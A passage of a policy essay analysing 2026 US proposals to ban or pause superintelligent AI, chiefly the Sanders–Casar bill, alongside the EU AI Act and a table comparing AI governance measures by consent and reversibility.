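Voters must accept or reject a candidate's policies together. Someone who backed Trump because of immigration couldn't also vote against his AI policy. Governments make thousands of decisions this way and couldn't work otherwise. Burke also argued that representatives should use their own judgment when voters disagree. Light regulation of AI is therefore within an elected president's authority, even though about eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development to a race. If the policy goes badly, voters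 can elect someone who will change it. But they may not be able to do that after a superintelligence is launched, so an election fought mostly over other issues is a poor mandate for launching one.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and some of them now want to ban superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who wrote the leading bill, had tried to make it an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in September, as quoted in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). But the bill was only six weeks old on election day, and many people who voted against data centres were thinking about their electricity costs. The result gives Democrats authority to hold hearings and pass laws on AI, but it doesn't show that voters had agreed to this bill.

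### The bill to ban superintelligence

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

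*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, defined superintelligence to include any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might have met that test. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

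Even the narrower definition covers more than superintelligence in the usual sense, since a system slightly better than people in 60% of fields would qualify. It's also unclear from the summary whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert. The part about disempowering humanity makes sense because an AI could be catastrophic without being good at most things. But it would be hard to apply, since nobody can safely test for that ability by letting a system try.

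The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, generally meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That much computing would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 29 days, if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The pause would therefore affect every frontier developer and many smaller ones.

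The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the threshold each year, and would probably need to. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, then in two years a developer could get the same result with a ninth of the computing power.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or release a new one. As The Standard describes it, that would also stop a company from retraining a model to repair a safety flaw, so the bill needs an exception for repairs. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. That could take longer than setting up the Department of Homeland Security, which took over most of its agencies a little over three months after President Bush signed the law. Those agencies already had staff and rules, whereas an AI department would have to hire people whom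 the companies also want. A president who disliked AI could also prolong the pause by leaving jobs in the department empty.

Afterwards, companies would need the department's approval both to develop and to deploy advanced models. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from working in the industry for 10 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, and that companies could forfeit assets. The sponsors call the harshest penalty for a company the "corporate death penalty".

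### The objections, and how the sponsors reply

A developer might evade the bill by hiding a training run or splitting it between sites. To prevent this, the sponsors propose inspections as well as prison sentences. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their computers and buildings. Inspections might work against large American companies, but they would give one official the concentrated power that Dean Ball fears. The president would nominate that official, and Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Sanders and Casar would also create an advisory board of scientists, but the secretary could ignore its advice.

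The sponsors respond to concerns about the bill's downsides by pointing to the danger. Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who has to "hit the brakes" and not merely slow down, Tom's Guide reports. Some people in the industry agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This is a good answer for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but it won't persuade someone who agrees with Ball's estimate of 0.01% or a patient who needs the research to continue.

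The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That was too harsh by September, when OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training, though each company still decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

Foreign rivals are the hardest problem. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so the controls would have some effect. But the domestic ban would begin before any other country had agreed to one. A shorter pause would show whether China would reciprocate, and would risk less of America's lead if it didn't.

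### A ban can be rushed too

Both bills were in committee that autumn, the Senate's in Commerce, Science and Transportation and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. They lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Tom's Hardware notes that Yassamin Ansari, who wants the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda, sits on two of the Oversight Committee's subcommittees and will now be in the majority.

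Wilkins reports that moderate Democrats may not support the bill. In the Senate, most bills can be blocked unless 60 members vote to end debate. Trump could also veto the bill, and if everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. A ban before he leaves office in January 2029 therefore needs his signature or many Republican votes. A narrower law has better prospects. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up existing bills on AI oversight.

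These obstacles would frustrate anyone who thinks Congress has "maybe a year", but they would also force the sponsors to win over people who disagree with them. Ansari wants action "on day 1". Congress shouldn't pass a permanent ban, a new department and 20-year prison terms that quickly, particularly when the sponsors revised the central definition within three weeks of announcing it. People need to know what counts as superintelligence if they could go to prison for building it.

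Sanders and Casar's bill would be easier to defend in two parts. Congress could first pass a pause of a few months with a fixed end date, and use that time to hold hearings, consult informed citizens and negotiate with China. It could then vote on the permanent ban before the pause ended. The Statement on Superintelligence would let a ban end when scientists and the public were satisfied, but the bill's ban would have no such condition. A later Congress could repeal it, but that might be hard once a department existed to enforce it.

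### Europe's slower route

The European Union has passed a binding law that covers frontier models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had almost nothing about general-purpose models. Lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations. The European Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it came into force that August. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

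The EU's AI Act sets the same threshold as Sanders and Casar, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer can keep working but must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The EU's AI Act has a better claim to public consent than anything the White House did, because elected representatives had years to examine it and could have refused it. The negotiators also managed to respond to a technology that spread rapidly halfway through the talks. But they needed more than three years, and the act mainly governs what companies offer in Europe, so it wouldn't stop a company in California from building a superintelligence for its own use.

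| Act | Who decided | Pressure claimed | Consent sought | Legal force | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project, proposed 2024 | Nobody yet; an advisory commission recommended it | Race with China | A vote in Congress on the money | None | Funding could stop, but perhaps not the AGI |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Parliament and member governments | Risks to safety and rights | Votes by elected representatives | Binding, with fines | Yes, by a new law |
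| Genesis Mission, 2025 | President | Scientific competition | None before the order, though Congress controls the money | Binds agencies | Yes, by a president or Congress |
| Order 14409, 2026 | President | AI-assisted hacking | None before the order; companies may decline | Binds agencies only | Yes, by any president |
| White House Accord, 2026 | President and six executives | Misbehaving AI and public distrust | Only the signatories' | None | Yes, a company can simply stop complying |
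| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Two governments | AI incidents | None needed for talks | No limits agreed | Yes |
| Superintelligence ban, proposed 2026 | Congress, if it passes | Loss of human control | Votes in both chambers | Criminal law, if enacted | Yes, by a new law, but not the lost time |

Most of the White House's unilateral actions were easy to reverse, which excuses much of the haste. But none of the American measures that took effect would require a company to get anyone's agreement before launching a superintelligence.
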